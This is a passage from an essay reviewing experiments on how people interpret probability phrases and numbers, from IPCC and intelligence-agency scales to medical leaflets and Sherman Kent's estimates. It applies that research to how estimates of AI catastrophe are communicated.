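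In the simplest experiments, people give a percentage for each phrase on a list. *Empirical Scaling of Common Numerical Probabilities Verbal Phrases* (1967) reports the answers of 188 people for 41 phrases. "Quite likely" came out at 79% and "quite unlikely" at 11%, although the two sound like opposites that should add up to 100%. A review of medical research, *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (2021), covered 24 studies and 145 phrases. "Rare" averaged 10% and "very likely" 84%, but answers varied widely between and within studies.

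Professional forecasters also disagree about what probability phrases mean. *Processing Linguistic Probabilities* (Budescu and Wallsten, 1995) describes a 1982 experiment in which Ruth Beyth-Marom asked political forecasters to translate 14 common phrases into numbers twice, first from a list and then in paragraphs from reports their own organisation had published. They disagreed more about most of the phrases when they read them in the paragraphs. Beyth-Marom suggested that other vague terms in the paragraphs, such as "hostile activities", may have caused this, or that the forecasters may have been influenced by their own opinion of the event or by how good or bad the outcome would be. All of these could also affect how a reader interprets the sentence "humanity is unlikely to lose control of AI".

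Speakers differ as much as readers do. When 20 people described 11 spinners, each with a different chance of winning, they used 111 different phrases. But each person is fairly consistent, according to several reviews cited in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (2019). One reader may always take "likely" to mean at least 50%, and another at least 75%. Some studies have cast doubt on this consistency.

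People also underestimate how much they disagree about what probability phrases mean. In 1988 Brun and Teigen asked doctors to give, for each of 14 phrases, a range that would include 90% of other doctors' interpretations. On average the ranges included less than 65% of them. Budescu and Wallsten had already called this kind of mistake an "illusion of communication".

### The probabilities one phrase covers

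A single reader may also accept many different percentages for the same phrase. To map these, Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, showed people pairs of spinners and asked which one a phrase described better, and how much better. From the answers they drew a curve for each person and phrase, called a membership function. The curve gives each probability *p* a score *μ*(*p*) from 0, if the phrase doesn't describe it at all, to 1, if the phrase describes it perfectly.

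The centre of the curve is an average of all the probabilities, weighted by how well the phrase fits them:

*W* = ∫ *p* *μ*(*p*) d*p* / ∫ *μ*(*p*) d*p*

Suppose one reader thinks "unlikely" describes 20% perfectly, and the fit falls linearly to zero at 0% and at 50%. *W* is then about 23%.

The researchers also asked for the lowest and highest probability each phrase could mean. The median gap between the two was about 10 percentage points for "almost impossible" and "almost certain", but more than 50 points for "possible". Calling AI catastrophe "possible" therefore leaves open a wide range of probabilities.

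Readers differ on how well "unlikely" describes very small chances. In a 1990 experiment by Budescu and Wallsten, two-thirds of the curves for "unlikely" peaked somewhere above zero, meaning that the word described very small chances less well. A quarter kept rising towards zero, meaning that the word fitted better the smaller the chance was. If a scientist calls extinction unlikely, some readers will think a chance of one in a thousand is a good example of what she means, and others will think she would have used a stronger word for it. The researchers may have counted too many curves as steadily rising, because they may not have shown people probabilities close enough to zero.

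Budescu and Wallsten also suggest that a person acting on a vague phrase ignores every probability that fits the phrase less well than some threshold, then picks one of the rest, and is more likely to pick those that fit better. In the example above, a threshold of 0.5 leaves everything from 10% to 35%, so the same reader might treat "unlikely" as 12% on one occasion and 30% on another. To test this, researchers asked ten people to choose repeatedly between a gamble with a visible spinner and a gamble described by a phrase. For nine of them, the model predicted how often they would choose the spinner to within 0.01 on average. This was an easy test, since the researchers had chosen each person's threshold to fit those same choices.

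### Official phrases with and without numbers

Some organisations publish scales that assign a range of percentages to each probability phrase. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines "unlikely" as below 33%, "likely" as above 66% and "very likely" as above 90%. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues tested these phrases on 25 groups of people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers generally took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

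In *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019), participants read sentences from IPCC reports. Some could follow a link to the IPCC's scale, which gives a range of probabilities for each phrase, while others saw the range in brackets after the phrase. People followed the link only about one time in eight. On average, 27% of answers agreed with the scale when readers had the link and 40% when they had the brackets. The IPCC's ranges are themselves confusing, because a 95% chance counts as both "likely" and "very likely".

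Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a scale used by US intelligence agencies. The scale's ranges don't overlap, and it defines "very unlikely" as 5–20% and "likely" as 55–80%. They showed eight sentences from intelligence reports to 924 members of the public, about half of them in Australia. After each sentence, participants gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the writer meant. The researchers measured how much each reader's range overlapped with the official one. For example, if a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

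| What readers saw | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase alone | 32% | 59% |
| Phrase with a link to the scale | 39% | 64% |
| Phrase with the range in a pop-up | 40% | 65% |
| Phrase with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people who had the link or the pop-up used it. The brackets worked much better, unsurprisingly, since readers could copy the answer from the sentence. Even with the brackets, nearly one in five best estimates fell outside the stated range. Readers also disagreed more about "unlikely" and "very unlikely", the phrases most people would use for AI catastrophe, than about "likely" and "very likely". The standard deviation of their best estimates was about 21 percentage points for the first pair and 13 for the second.

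The overlap measure penalizes readers whose ranges are narrower than the scale's. If the official range for "even chance" is 40–60% and a reader answers 45–55%, the overlap is 50%, even though the reader's whole range falls within the official one. Mandel and Irwin corrected this in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* (2021). Their measure raised the scores in every group but left the advantage of the brackets unchanged.

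Neither experiment included a group that saw numbers alone. Another experiment did, with 1,202 people in Canada and the United States who read an analyst's forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive. Participants first saw NATO's scale, most of them with its percentages. When the forecast contained only a word, the median answer was about 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". Many people had answered 50%, and when the researchers excluded them, both medians moved into the official ranges. People whose forecast contained a range such as 60–90% gave answers much closer to the intended meaning, and adding the word to the range made no clear difference.

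Putting a word before a number can also distort how readers interpret an estimate. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (2019) describes an experiment by Jenkins and colleagues that compared "unlikely", "20% chance", "unlikely [20% chance]" and "20% chance [unlikely]". People tended to choose outcomes at the very end of the possible range or beyond it when the format began with "unlikely", but not when the number came first. Budescu (2016), however, recommended that the IPCC use both words and numbers, because some readers prefer one and some the other. He also wanted IPCC authors to be able to give a narrower range than the scale's, such as "likely (65–75%)", when their data justified it.

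### Words for small chances in medicine

Most public estimates of AI catastrophe are well below 50%, and the best evidence on how people interpret words for low probabilities comes from leaflets about side effects. European leaflets have long used words such as "common" and "rare" with defined meanings. A review, *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (2026), describes an experiment with 120 patients taking statins. Patients who read that a side effect was "common" estimated its chance at 34.2% on average, while those who read the equivalent number estimated 8.1%. For "rare", the averages were 18.0% and 2.1%.

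*Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* (2020) likewise found that people's risk estimates were higher and less accurate with words alone than with words and numbers together. The difference was greater for small chances. But numbers alone can work better than the two together. In 2016, Knapp and colleagues compared "common" plus "up to 1 in 10" with "up to 1 in 10" alone. Readers overestimated the risk in both cases, but far more when the word was included.

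These results count against the idea that words are the more cautious choice. A spokesman who calls AI catastrophe "rare" to avoid alarming people might leave them with a higher estimate than if he had said 2%. We can't be sure the effect would be as large as it is for side effects, because patients know that side effects happen but have no such experience of AI catastrophe.

### Severity and prior expectations

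Readers may interpret the same word as a higher probability when the outcome is worse. In three experiments with medical scenarios by Weber and Hilton (1990), participants said what probability a phrase conveyed, how serious the condition was and how common they thought it was. On average, they gave phrases higher probabilities when the condition was more serious. Wintle and colleagues cite later work on environmental risks by Harris and Corner (2011) as evidence that severity affects interpretation.

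Severity is hard to separate from rarity, because serious illnesses are usually less common than mild ones. Merz and colleagues found in 1991 that people assigned lower numbers to some probability phrases when the outcome was more severe. In another study that year, cancer patients gave similar answers whether the possible side effect of a blood transfusion was illness or death.

The evidence that expectations matter is more consistent. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox showed in 1986 that people take "probable" to mean a higher chance of snow in the North Carolina mountains in December than in October. Across nine phrases, the difference between common and uncommon events averaged more than 11 percentage points, although it was smaller for phrases such as "improbable". Expectations also affected professional weather forecasters, who could use "chance" in rain forecasts only for 30–50%. Outside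 their own subject, they took it to mean 39% on average for a twisted ankle being sprained rather than broken, and 18% for a flu shot having life-threatening effects. The more severe outcome got the lower number, presumably because the forecasters knew it was rare.

Readers should attach a higher number to a probability word when it describes AI catastrophe, because the event is severe, but a lower one if they think the event is far-fetched. Because readers disagree about how rare such an event is, someone who already fears AI may take "a real chance" to mean 30%, while someone who thinks AI catastrophe is science fiction may take it to mean 1%. Each would then, without noticing, attribute to the speaker something close to what they already believed.

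Tsao and Wallsten found that the meaning of "even chance" also depends on the number of possible outcomes. The phrase best fitted 50% when there were two outcomes and 25% when there were four. People who divide the future into catastrophe and no catastrophe may therefore use "likely" differently from people who have several kinds of catastrophe in mind.

### Words that favour one side

Two phrases can convey the same chance and still lead readers to opposite conclusions. "It is possible that the treatment will help" makes people think of reasons why it might, while "it is doubtful" makes them think of reasons why it might not. Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun called this property directionality. In one of their experiments, nearly three times as many people endorsed a treatment with "some possibility" of working as endorsed one whose effect was "quite uncertain", even though a separate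 group gave the two phrases the same probability.

*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that words convey a recommendation to readers more clearly than they convey a probability, while numbers do the opposite. Critics worry that a percentage makes an opinion look like a finding, but a phrase can make it look like advice. Someone who thinks the chance is 10% could say "there is a possibility that AI will kill everyone," which sounds like an argument for precautions, or "it is doubtful that AI will kill everyone," which sounds like an argument against them.

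Readers can also take "unlikely" to mean that something won't happen. Teigen and colleagues found that people most often connect "unlikely" and "improbable" with outcomes that never occur. For example, they think an "improbable" exam grade is one that nobody has received, not one that a few students have. In the leaflet studies, by contrast, people overestimated chances that were described in words. Those studies also used a different task, asking people to estimate a percentage rather than name an outcome that the word would fit. A forecaster who calls extinction unlikely because she thinks the chance is 10% may leave some readers thinking it is 30% and others thinking it won't happen.

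### Speakers prefer words and listeners prefer numbers

In an experiment Erev and Cohen published in 1990, four basketball experts described the chances of events in coming games in any way they liked. Three used words for almost every prediction. But of the 36 students who had to rank gambles based on these forecasts, 27 always chose to see the numbers and only 4 always chose the words. Brun and Teigen found the same in medicine, where 50 of 66 doctors preferred to express chances in words and 38 of 64 patients preferred to hear them in numbers.

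In a survey of 442 students, 65% preferred to express probabilities in words, 70% preferred to receive them as numbers, and 35% held both preferences. Almost nobody preferred to give numbers and receive words. The students said that words were easier and more natural, and that numbers were more precise. Most said they would use numbers themselves if they had solid evidence or the occasion was important enough.

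Budescu and Wallsten think speakers choose words to show that their opinions are vague. This is the best argument for the critics' preference for words, since somebody with a vague opinion about AI catastrophe would mislead people by giving an exact number. But a range of numbers also shows that an opinion is vague, and roughly where it lies. A listener can learn how unsure the speaker is from "somewhere between 2% and 20%" but has to guess from "unlikely".

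Forecasters may also have less creditable reasons for preferring words to numbers. Beyth-Marom suspected that they like words because nobody can check a verbal forecast afterwards. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2024) compares people who had a financial incentive to persuade with people who had an incentive to be accurate. Some participants described the chances of abstract events to strangers online, and others were academics who described research findings to government officials. The paper concludes that people use words strategically to persuade. For example, an expert who knows that a probability is 57% and wants it to sound higher would be lying if she said 66%, but not if she said "probable".

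Vagueness can also benefit a group. Erev, Wallsten and Neal put people in groups of seven. One member saw a spinner with three sectors and described the chances to three others, who then placed bets. When the group earned most if the bets differed, the person describing the spinner increasingly used words instead of numbers. This didn't happen when the group earned most if everyone bet the same way. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement may have gained support in a similar way, since people with very different estimates could all sign it.

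### Tasks where words did as well

Despite these misunderstandings, people often decide about as well with words as with numbers. In 1988 Budescu, Weinberg and Wallsten asked people to describe spinners in words and in numbers, and then to bid for lotteries described in the same terms. The participants won 1.2% more and lost 4.7% less when the chances were given as numbers, but their bids were almost identical. Because they were interpreting their own words, Budescu and Wallsten repeated the experiment with pairs, in which one person described the spinner and the other made the bid. The average bids were again the same. Erev and Cohen's students also ranked the basketball gambles equally well whether the forecasts used words or numbers.

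People can judge about as accurately in words as in numbers. Wallsten, Budescu and Zwick (1993) gave 21 people 600 statements about geography, demography and history, half of them false. Participants said how confident they were in each statement, using words in some sessions and numbers in others. The researchers then used each person's membership functions to convert the words into numbers. The two sets of answers agreed closely. People were somewhat more overconfident in words, but they answered "0.5" more often than "toss-up", perhaps because 0.5 was a safe way to record a vague opinion.

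Still, individual readers can misunderstand the words even when the averages are equal. In the experiment with pairs, the variance of the bids was 2.44 times as high with words as with numbers. Over many small bets, a person who reads "unlikely" as 35% and later as 5% will do about as well as someone who reads it as 20% every time. But a government that must decide once whether to pay for a precaution can't make up for a misreading in later decisions. If the precaution is worth taking only above 10%, the government will pay for it if it reads "unlikely" as 35% but not if it reads it as 5%.

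The laboratory tasks were also simple. Budescu and Wallsten mention one exception, an experiment in which people had to estimate how often an event would happen. Words did as well as numbers when there were two possible outcomes but worse when there were four. In another experiment, people gave more weight to what they could win when the chances were given in words, and more weight to the chances when they were given in numbers.

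### Readers take numbers loosely too

Readers also interpret numbers in different ways. In 1991 Mullet and Rivet asked French-speaking children and adolescents to rate sentences about pupils' chances of passing or failing a school year. Their ratings varied about as much for numbers such as "a one-in-four chance" as for words such as "doubtful". Shapiro and Wallsten (1994) had people mark the best, highest and lowest meaning of each expression on a scale without figures. Numbers covered a narrower range than words, but still more than a single point. Expectations about how common an event was also affected how people interpreted both words and numbers.

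Readers may understand a number and still misjudge what it means for them. According to *Beyond Fracture Probability* (2026), patients often regard a 20% risk of breaking a bone as low or intermediate, although doctors consider it high. Lina Khan and her critics similarly disagreed about whether a 15% chance of AI catastrophe was low or high.

Advice on presenting medical risks suggests why estimates of AI catastrophe may be especially hard to understand. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (2013) recommends wording a risk as 10 in every 100 people with a condition developing diabetes each year. It advises against "the chance of developing diabetes is 10%", because that leaves out the group the 10% refers to. Nobody can word the risk of AI catastrophe in the recommended way, because there is no such group of cases.

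Better graphics may not solve the problem. The Making Numbers Meaningful project reviewed experiments that presented health figures to the public in two or more formats. Its 2024 commentary, *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, concludes that there is not enough evidence to support such graphics.

### AI catastrophe in words

On the IPCC's scale, people who put the chance of AI catastrophe at 2%, just over 10% (Hubinger) and 20% (Musk) could all call it "unlikely". An official who heard only that word couldn't tell which of them would support a precaution that is worth taking if the chance is above 5%. A different scale wouldn't remove the problem. A 15% chance is "unlikely" to the IPCC but "very unlikely" to the US intelligence agencies, and few readers look up either scale.

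The experiments weaken the critics' case for words, at least when someone has an estimate and wants to communicate it. They don't answer the charge that the estimate lacks a basis, because most of them measured how well an estimate passed from one person to another, not how good the estimate was. The researchers in those experiments already knew the right answer, either because they had built the spinner or because an official scale defined the phrase. Teigen's *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (2022) notes that numbers based on intuition are often overconfident when compared with actual outcomes.

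## Experiments on how numbers change judgement and decisions

In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal asked President Obama for 40,000 more soldiers in Afghanistan, which he said offered "the best prospect for success". He didn't give a probability. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2016), in *It Matters Whether Probabilities are Expressed in Numbers Versus Words*, ask what would have happened if he had put the chance of success at 35%. The figure might have made the plan look better researched than it was, or drawn attention to the 65% chance of failure.

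Critics of numeric estimates of AI catastrophe expect people to trust a risk estimate more when it contains a number, even if the number is a guess. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that people tend to do this because most of the probabilities they meet come from a sound method. US intelligence agencies gave a similar reason in 2007 for leaving numbers out of a report, saying that numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend".

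### National security officials given words or numbers

In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this claim on 407 national security officials, 208 at the US National War College and 199 at Air University. About 62% were US military officers, mostly lieutenant colonels, colonels and their naval equivalents. Another 25% were civilians from the intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies, and 13% were foreign officers. The researchers also recruited 3,017 members of the public through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks.

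In one scenario, the Islamic State group is holding three American aid workers, possibly in a compound in Syria. Some participants read that the hostages were "likely" to be there and that, if so, special forces were "very likely" to bring them out alive. Others read 65% and 80% instead. Participants also read the chance that the raid would kill or wound soldiers ("even chance" or 50%) and civilians ("unlikely" or 35%). They then used seven-point scales to rate their support for the raid and for waiting for more information.

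Two further scenarios concerned a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting an insurgency. Each of the three scenarios had neutral, more optimistic and more pessimistic versions. The Air University officials saw only the neutral version of the hostage rescue.

If numbers created an illusion of rigour, people given them might support action more, react more strongly to both good and bad odds, or see less need to wait. Friedman and colleagues found none of these effects. The table shows how average support changed when numbers replaced words, with an asterisk where the change was statistically significant at the 5% level.

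| Scenario | National War College | Air University | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostage rescue, neutral | −0.92* | −0.81* | −0.98* |
| Drone strike, neutral | −0.55 | not asked | −0.86* |
| Aid to local forces, neutral | +0.19 | not asked | −0.45* |
| All scenarios and versions | −0.10 | not asked | −0.45* |

People given numbers were also more willing to wait for information. At Air University, average support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Numbers had no consistent effect on how confident participants felt about their decisions.

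The evidence that support fell is strong for the public but weaker for officials. Across all the scenarios, support at the National War College fell by 0.10, which could easily be due to chance. The statistically significant falls among officials were in the neutral hostage rescue scenario, although officials and the public reacted to it by similar amounts.

The numbers may also have implied a riskier raid than the words did. The researchers chose each percentage from the middle of the range an official scale gave the word, but readers don't usually interpret the words that way. According to a review of earlier studies that Friedman and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper, people typically take "unlikely" to mean 16%, "likely" 69% and "very likely" 85%. Under those interpretations, the raid had about a 59% chance of saving the hostages and a 16% chance of harming civilians, while the figures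 shown to the other participants implied 52% and 35%. The participants who saw numbers would therefore have had good reason to support the raid less, even if the format made no difference.

This makes it harder to rule out that numbers create an illusion of rigour. Numbers could have made the analysis seem more reliable while the worse odds made the raid less attractive, and the experiment would have measured only the combined effect. Participants who read words saw the official scale's seven phrases listed in order, which may have brought their interpretations closer to the intended ones.

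Both versions of the hostage scenario included a warning that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information, so the result applies best to numbers that come with a similar warning. Hinton gives one when he calls his estimate a wild guess, but a headline that repeats only "10–20%" leaves it out.

If officials did become more cautious after hearing a numeric probability of AI catastrophe, it isn't obvious what they would do. In the hostage scenario, the cautious choice was to call off the raid. An official who hears that AI has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe could think the risky choice is to restrict AI or to let its development continue.

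### People who had to produce the numbers

The second experiment was less favourable to numbers. Friedman and colleagues asked the National War College officials and 1,561 members of the public to judge the chances that statements about foreign affairs were true. Thirty questions had known answers, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, and five were forecasts for the following months. Some participants answered in percentages, while others chose from seven phrases running from "remote" to "almost certain".

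To compare the two groups fairly, the researchers sorted the percentages into the same seven steps as the phrases. They then scored every answer in a step as if it were the average percentage given in that step for that question. Answers of 60% and 70%, for example, both counted as "likely" and received the same score. The extra precision of percentages therefore could not help or hurt either group, and the comparison shows only whether people chose a better step when they answered in words.

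The average Brier score was 14% worse with numbers than with words among the officials, and 11% worse among the public. People who used numbers chose the ends of the scale more often. The officials' answers were on average 26 percentage points from 50% when they gave numbers and 19 points when they used words. This tendency to give extreme answers accounted for the whole difference in accuracy.

Friedman and colleagues suggest this may be because choosing a phrase keeps some people from being overconfident. Someone who is nearly sure of a statement may lower their percentage from 100% to 95% to leave room for doubt. If asked for a phrase instead, they may avoid "almost certain" for the same reason and choose "very likely", which official scales extend down to 80% or lower.

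But people may have avoided "remote" and "almost certain" because they thought those phrases were more extreme than they are on the official scale. On that scale "remote" covers everything up to 14%, while many people would use it only for chances of 2% or 3%. When the researchers scored the phrases by their usual meanings, numbers were 6% worse for officials and 4% worse for the public, a smaller but still statistically significant effect.

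The paper attributes the problem mainly to weaker judges. Without the quarter of participants with the worst scores, the disadvantage of numbers shrank to 5% among officials and 3% among the public. Among people who scored better than the median, it was no longer statistically significant. But part of this change is automatic, because people who answered in numbers had worse scores. Removing the worst scores therefore removes more of them and makes the groups look more alike. A fairer test would rank people on one set of questions and compare them on another.

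This experiment supports part of the false-precision objection because it suggests that asking for a number can make a judgement worse, regardless of how its audience interprets it. If the same happens with AI, someone who could sensibly call a catastrophe "unlikely" may say 2% when asked for a number, although their knowledge justifies something like 10%. The critics' complaint about unsupported exactness would then apply to the estimate itself.

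Overconfidence in this experiment meant giving answers too close to 0% or 100%, so the bias would not make estimates of AI catastrophe too high in general. Correcting for it would lower Yampolskiy's 99.99%, raise Andreessen's 0% and probably raise a figure of 2%. But a low number isn't always overconfident, since some events are rare, and nobody knows whether AI catastrophe is one of them.

Training may reduce the problem. Friedman and colleagues cite evidence from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, that an hour of training made people markedly less overconfident. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a later study of 1,894 national security officials, found that even two minutes of training helped.

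### Exact figures as a sign of knowledge

Other experiments varied how exact a figure was and tested what listeners concluded from it. According to the philosopher Paul Grice's theory of conversation, listeners assume that a cooperative speaker gives them as much detail as they need, but no more than the speaker's knowledge supports. For example, people might worry when a friend is half an hour late if she said she would arrive in 115 minutes, but not if she said two hours.

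Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, found that the same time estimate seemed more exact when it was given in smaller units. Ninety students read that a construction project would take "1 year", "12 months" or "52 weeks", then marked the earliest and latest dates on which they thought it might finish. The average gap between those dates was 140 days for the estimate in years, 105 for months and 84 for weeks.

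The unit also affected people's choices. Participants imagined hiring a satellite navigation device for a 90-minute walk in difficult terrain. 57% chose the cheaper device when the description listed its battery life as 120 minutes, but only 26% chose it when the description listed "up to 2 hours".

Listeners drew these conclusions only if they thought the speaker knew enough. In another experiment, 128 people read that a new car would reach the market in "2 years" or "104 weeks". When the estimate came from the company's chief research officer, they expected any delay to last 17.6 months on average if he gave it in years, but 9.6 months if he gave it in weeks. When it came from a rumour on a fan website, the unit made no significant difference. The evidence that the source mattered was fairly weak for this measure (*p* = 0.08), but Zhang and Schwarz found a similar pattern when they compared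 a trustworthy power company with one that had falsified its accounts.

Zhang and Schwarz (2013) argue that the same reasoning should apply to exact and rounded numbers. That would justify the worry Lewis describes, that "12%" suggests a guess accurate to the nearest percentage point. It also means the impression charge depends on whom the audience believes. People who think Hinton is in a position to know the chance of extinction may read a lot into an exact figure from him, but those who agree with Huang that such figures have no scientific basis should read much less into it.

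Exact figures can also make a speaker seem more confident. According to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer had people compare answers such as "2,611 miles" and "2,600 miles", and participants thought that whoever gave the more exact answers was more confident. The researchers then paid 163 people to play a game of guessing the prices of goods after hearing suggestions such as "$60" or "$63" from an audience. When the players had to choose audience members to advise them in later rounds, they preferred those whose suggestions had been more exact. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* points out that these choices reflected how confident the advisers seemed, which is not the same as expertise.

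Listeners do have some reason to trust exact numbers, however. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that people's estimates tended to be more accurate when they had more significant figures, and that the number of figures gave information that people's own confidence ratings did not. An exact answer is therefore reasonable evidence of knowledge when a speaker chooses the digits to match what they know, but not when the digits come from multiplying rough guesses together, as the blogger's 2.76% did.

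### Decimals on a small risk

Most of those experiments used distances, prices and times. Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues tested decimals on a small probability in *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable* (2011). They asked 3,422 American adults to imagine using a website that calculated their lifetime risk of kidney cancer. After answering questions about their health, each person received a figure close to 2%, given either as a whole number or with one to three decimal places, such as 2.1%, 2.13% or 2.133%.

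Between 7% and 10% more people rated the risk estimate highly believable when it was a whole number than when it had decimals. The risk felt slightly larger to those who saw decimals, and their odds of later recalling a figure within 50% of the true value were 30–39% lower. The differences in believability and perceived size were tiny, and most people who compared two versions side by side said they seemed equally believable.

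If this result carries over to AI, 2.76% would be slightly less convincing than 3%. Decimals may fail to impress readers of cancer risk estimates because few people believe a website can know their risk to a thousandth of a percentage point. *Context, precision, and social perception* also concludes, from two experiments, that what an exact number conveys about a speaker depends heavily on the situation.

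Witteman and colleagues also gave some people a questionnaire with 17 questions instead of 11, because they thought it might make the result seem more credible. The extra questions had no significant effect on how believable people found the figure. This is weak evidence against the idea that appearing thorough is enough to win people's trust.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

A speaker can give a range when a single figure would suggest too much knowledge. Experts may worry that a range makes them look incompetent, and some evidence supports this worry. Zhang and Schwarz describe an earlier experiment in which people chose between two estimates of a quantity whose true value was $22.5 billion. About 80% preferred "$18–20 billion" to "$20–40 billion", apparently because it was narrower, although only the second range included the true value. Listeners may likewise prefer a forecaster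 who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 15% to one who says 1–40%, even if the first has no better evidence.

Gaertig and Simmons (2023) tested whether people are more likely to follow a best estimate when it comes with a range. In 12 studies, 17,615 people could earn money by choosing between their own forecast and an adviser's, which was either a number alone or a number with a confidence interval. In all but one study, people were more likely to choose the adviser's forecast when it included an interval, although the difference wasn't always statistically significant. Someone who says "about 15%, but it could be anywhere from 2% to 40%" may therefore be more persuasive than someone who says "15%".

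Another five experiments, with 5,780 people in total, measured trust directly, using facts about subjects such as immigration and global warming. One of them ran on the BBC News website. People noticed when they were told that a figure was uncertain, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. Somebody could in principle establish these facts, so readers may have thought that experts could measure them despite the uncertainty. Readers have less reason to think that experts can measure the chance of extinction.

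*Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes Budescu and Wallsten's rule that an estimate should be as precise as the uncertainty of the outcome allows. A speaker who gives an exact prediction of something nobody can calculate loses credibility, while a range can preserve it. On this view, Hinton is wise to say 10–20%, and listeners would be right to trust him less if he said 14%.

According to *When leaders disclose uncertainty*, earlier research suggests that people value honesty and openness but also want leaders to appear confident. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* notes that confidence stops helping when people can see how accurate a speaker has been. People who give AI catastrophe a 99% or 0% chance with no end date set no point at which their accuracy can be checked, so they can keep whatever authority their confidence has won them.

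### Unanswerable questions and unfamiliar stakes

Friedman and colleagues included five questions that nobody could settle at the time. One asked for the chance that senior members of Pakistan's intelligence services had known where Osama bin Laden was hiding. Participants spread their answers across the scale much as they did on the other questions, and the difference between answers in words and answers in numbers was similar. They don't seem to have become more tentative when nobody could check their answers. We can't tell whether answers to these questions were also less accurate when given in numbers, because we don't know the truth.

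The stakes in these experiments were also much smaller than extinction. The hostage raid could kill three hostages and some soldiers and civilians. Military officers are familiar with such losses and have some sense of what it means to order a raid with a 50% chance of casualties, but nobody has a comparable sense of a 15% chance of human extinction.

Lina Khan's optimism despite estimating a 15% chance of AI catastrophe bewildered specialists, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. They think that most people lack the training to use very small or very large numbers in decisions and instead sort them into groups such as "insignificantly small". Khan may simply have felt optimistic compared with people who give much higher figures. But if she did regard 15% as a small risk, she gave the number too little weight, which is the opposite of the usual worry that an illusion of rigour will lead people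 to give numbers too much.

Researchers could separate these two effects by giving officials the same proposal to regulate AI with a risk estimate of "15%", "unlikely" or no estimate. They would need to ask officials whether they supported the proposal, how large the risk seemed, and what evidence they thought the estimate rested on. An official might believe that 15% came from careful research and still dismiss it as small.

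## Evidence from intelligence agencies

Intelligence analysts often judge things that nobody can observe directly, such as whether a foreign government will start a war. Since the 1950s they have argued over whether to put numbers on these judgements, and opponents of numbers have used many of the same arguments as critics of p(doom). But most intelligence forecasts can eventually be compared with what happened, so researchers can measure how accurate they were.

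### The attack on Yugoslavia

In March 1951 the Board of National Estimates, which drafted joint forecasts for the US intelligence agencies, reported that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked a board member, Sherman Kent, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

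In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent writes that he then asked the other board members what they had meant. Their answers ranged from a 20 percent chance of an attack to an 80 percent chance. They had all worked on the sentence and approved it without noticing that they disagreed. It was the board's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent wondered how many of the earlier ones members had approved without really agreeing.

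Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, responded by trying to define the board's vocabulary. They first assigned odds to 11 phrases, but soon decided that the evidence didn't justify such sharp distinctions and that readers wouldn't notice them. Kent therefore accepted the granularity charge against his own first scale. The second scale had five steps, centred on 7% ("almost certainly not"), 30% ("probably not"), 50%, 75% ("probable") and 93% ("almost certain"), each with a margin of between 5 and 12 percentage points. It still had no phrase for a 15% chance, because "almost certainly not" ended at 12% and "probably not" began at 20%.

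Some colleagues, whom Kent called "poets", resisted. One accused him of using artificial definitions to give language "a bogus precision". Kent had defined his words but had not asked analysts to print percentages in their reports. The charge of false precision can therefore apply to defined words as well as to numbers. Critics who would rather call AI catastrophe "a serious danger" than give it a 15% chance could face the same charge if they were asked to define the phrase.

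Kent thought some questions could not be estimated. He wanted to reserve the word "possible", with no adjective, for important events that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could judge. Narayanan and Kapoor hold a similar view of AI catastrophe. Kent found that officials rarely accepted such an answer, and some threatened to get their estimate from people who knew less.

When Kent's office had to guess how a foreign power might divide its future nuclear material among weapons that didn't yet exist, it printed a warning in red across the tables in case somebody separated them from the text. Estimates of AI catastrophe carry no such warning, and people have repeated Hubinger's figure with a different date or attributed it to a different speaker.

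### A fair chance at the Bay of Pigs

Ten years after the Yugoslavia estimate, President Kennedy asked his military chiefs to assess a plan for Cuban exiles to invade Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. They agreed among themselves that its chance of success was about 30%, but their report said only that it had "a fair chance of success". The report's author, General David Gray, said they had expected readers to take this as "not too good". Kennedy thought the phrase meant the odds were favourable and approved the invasion, which failed.

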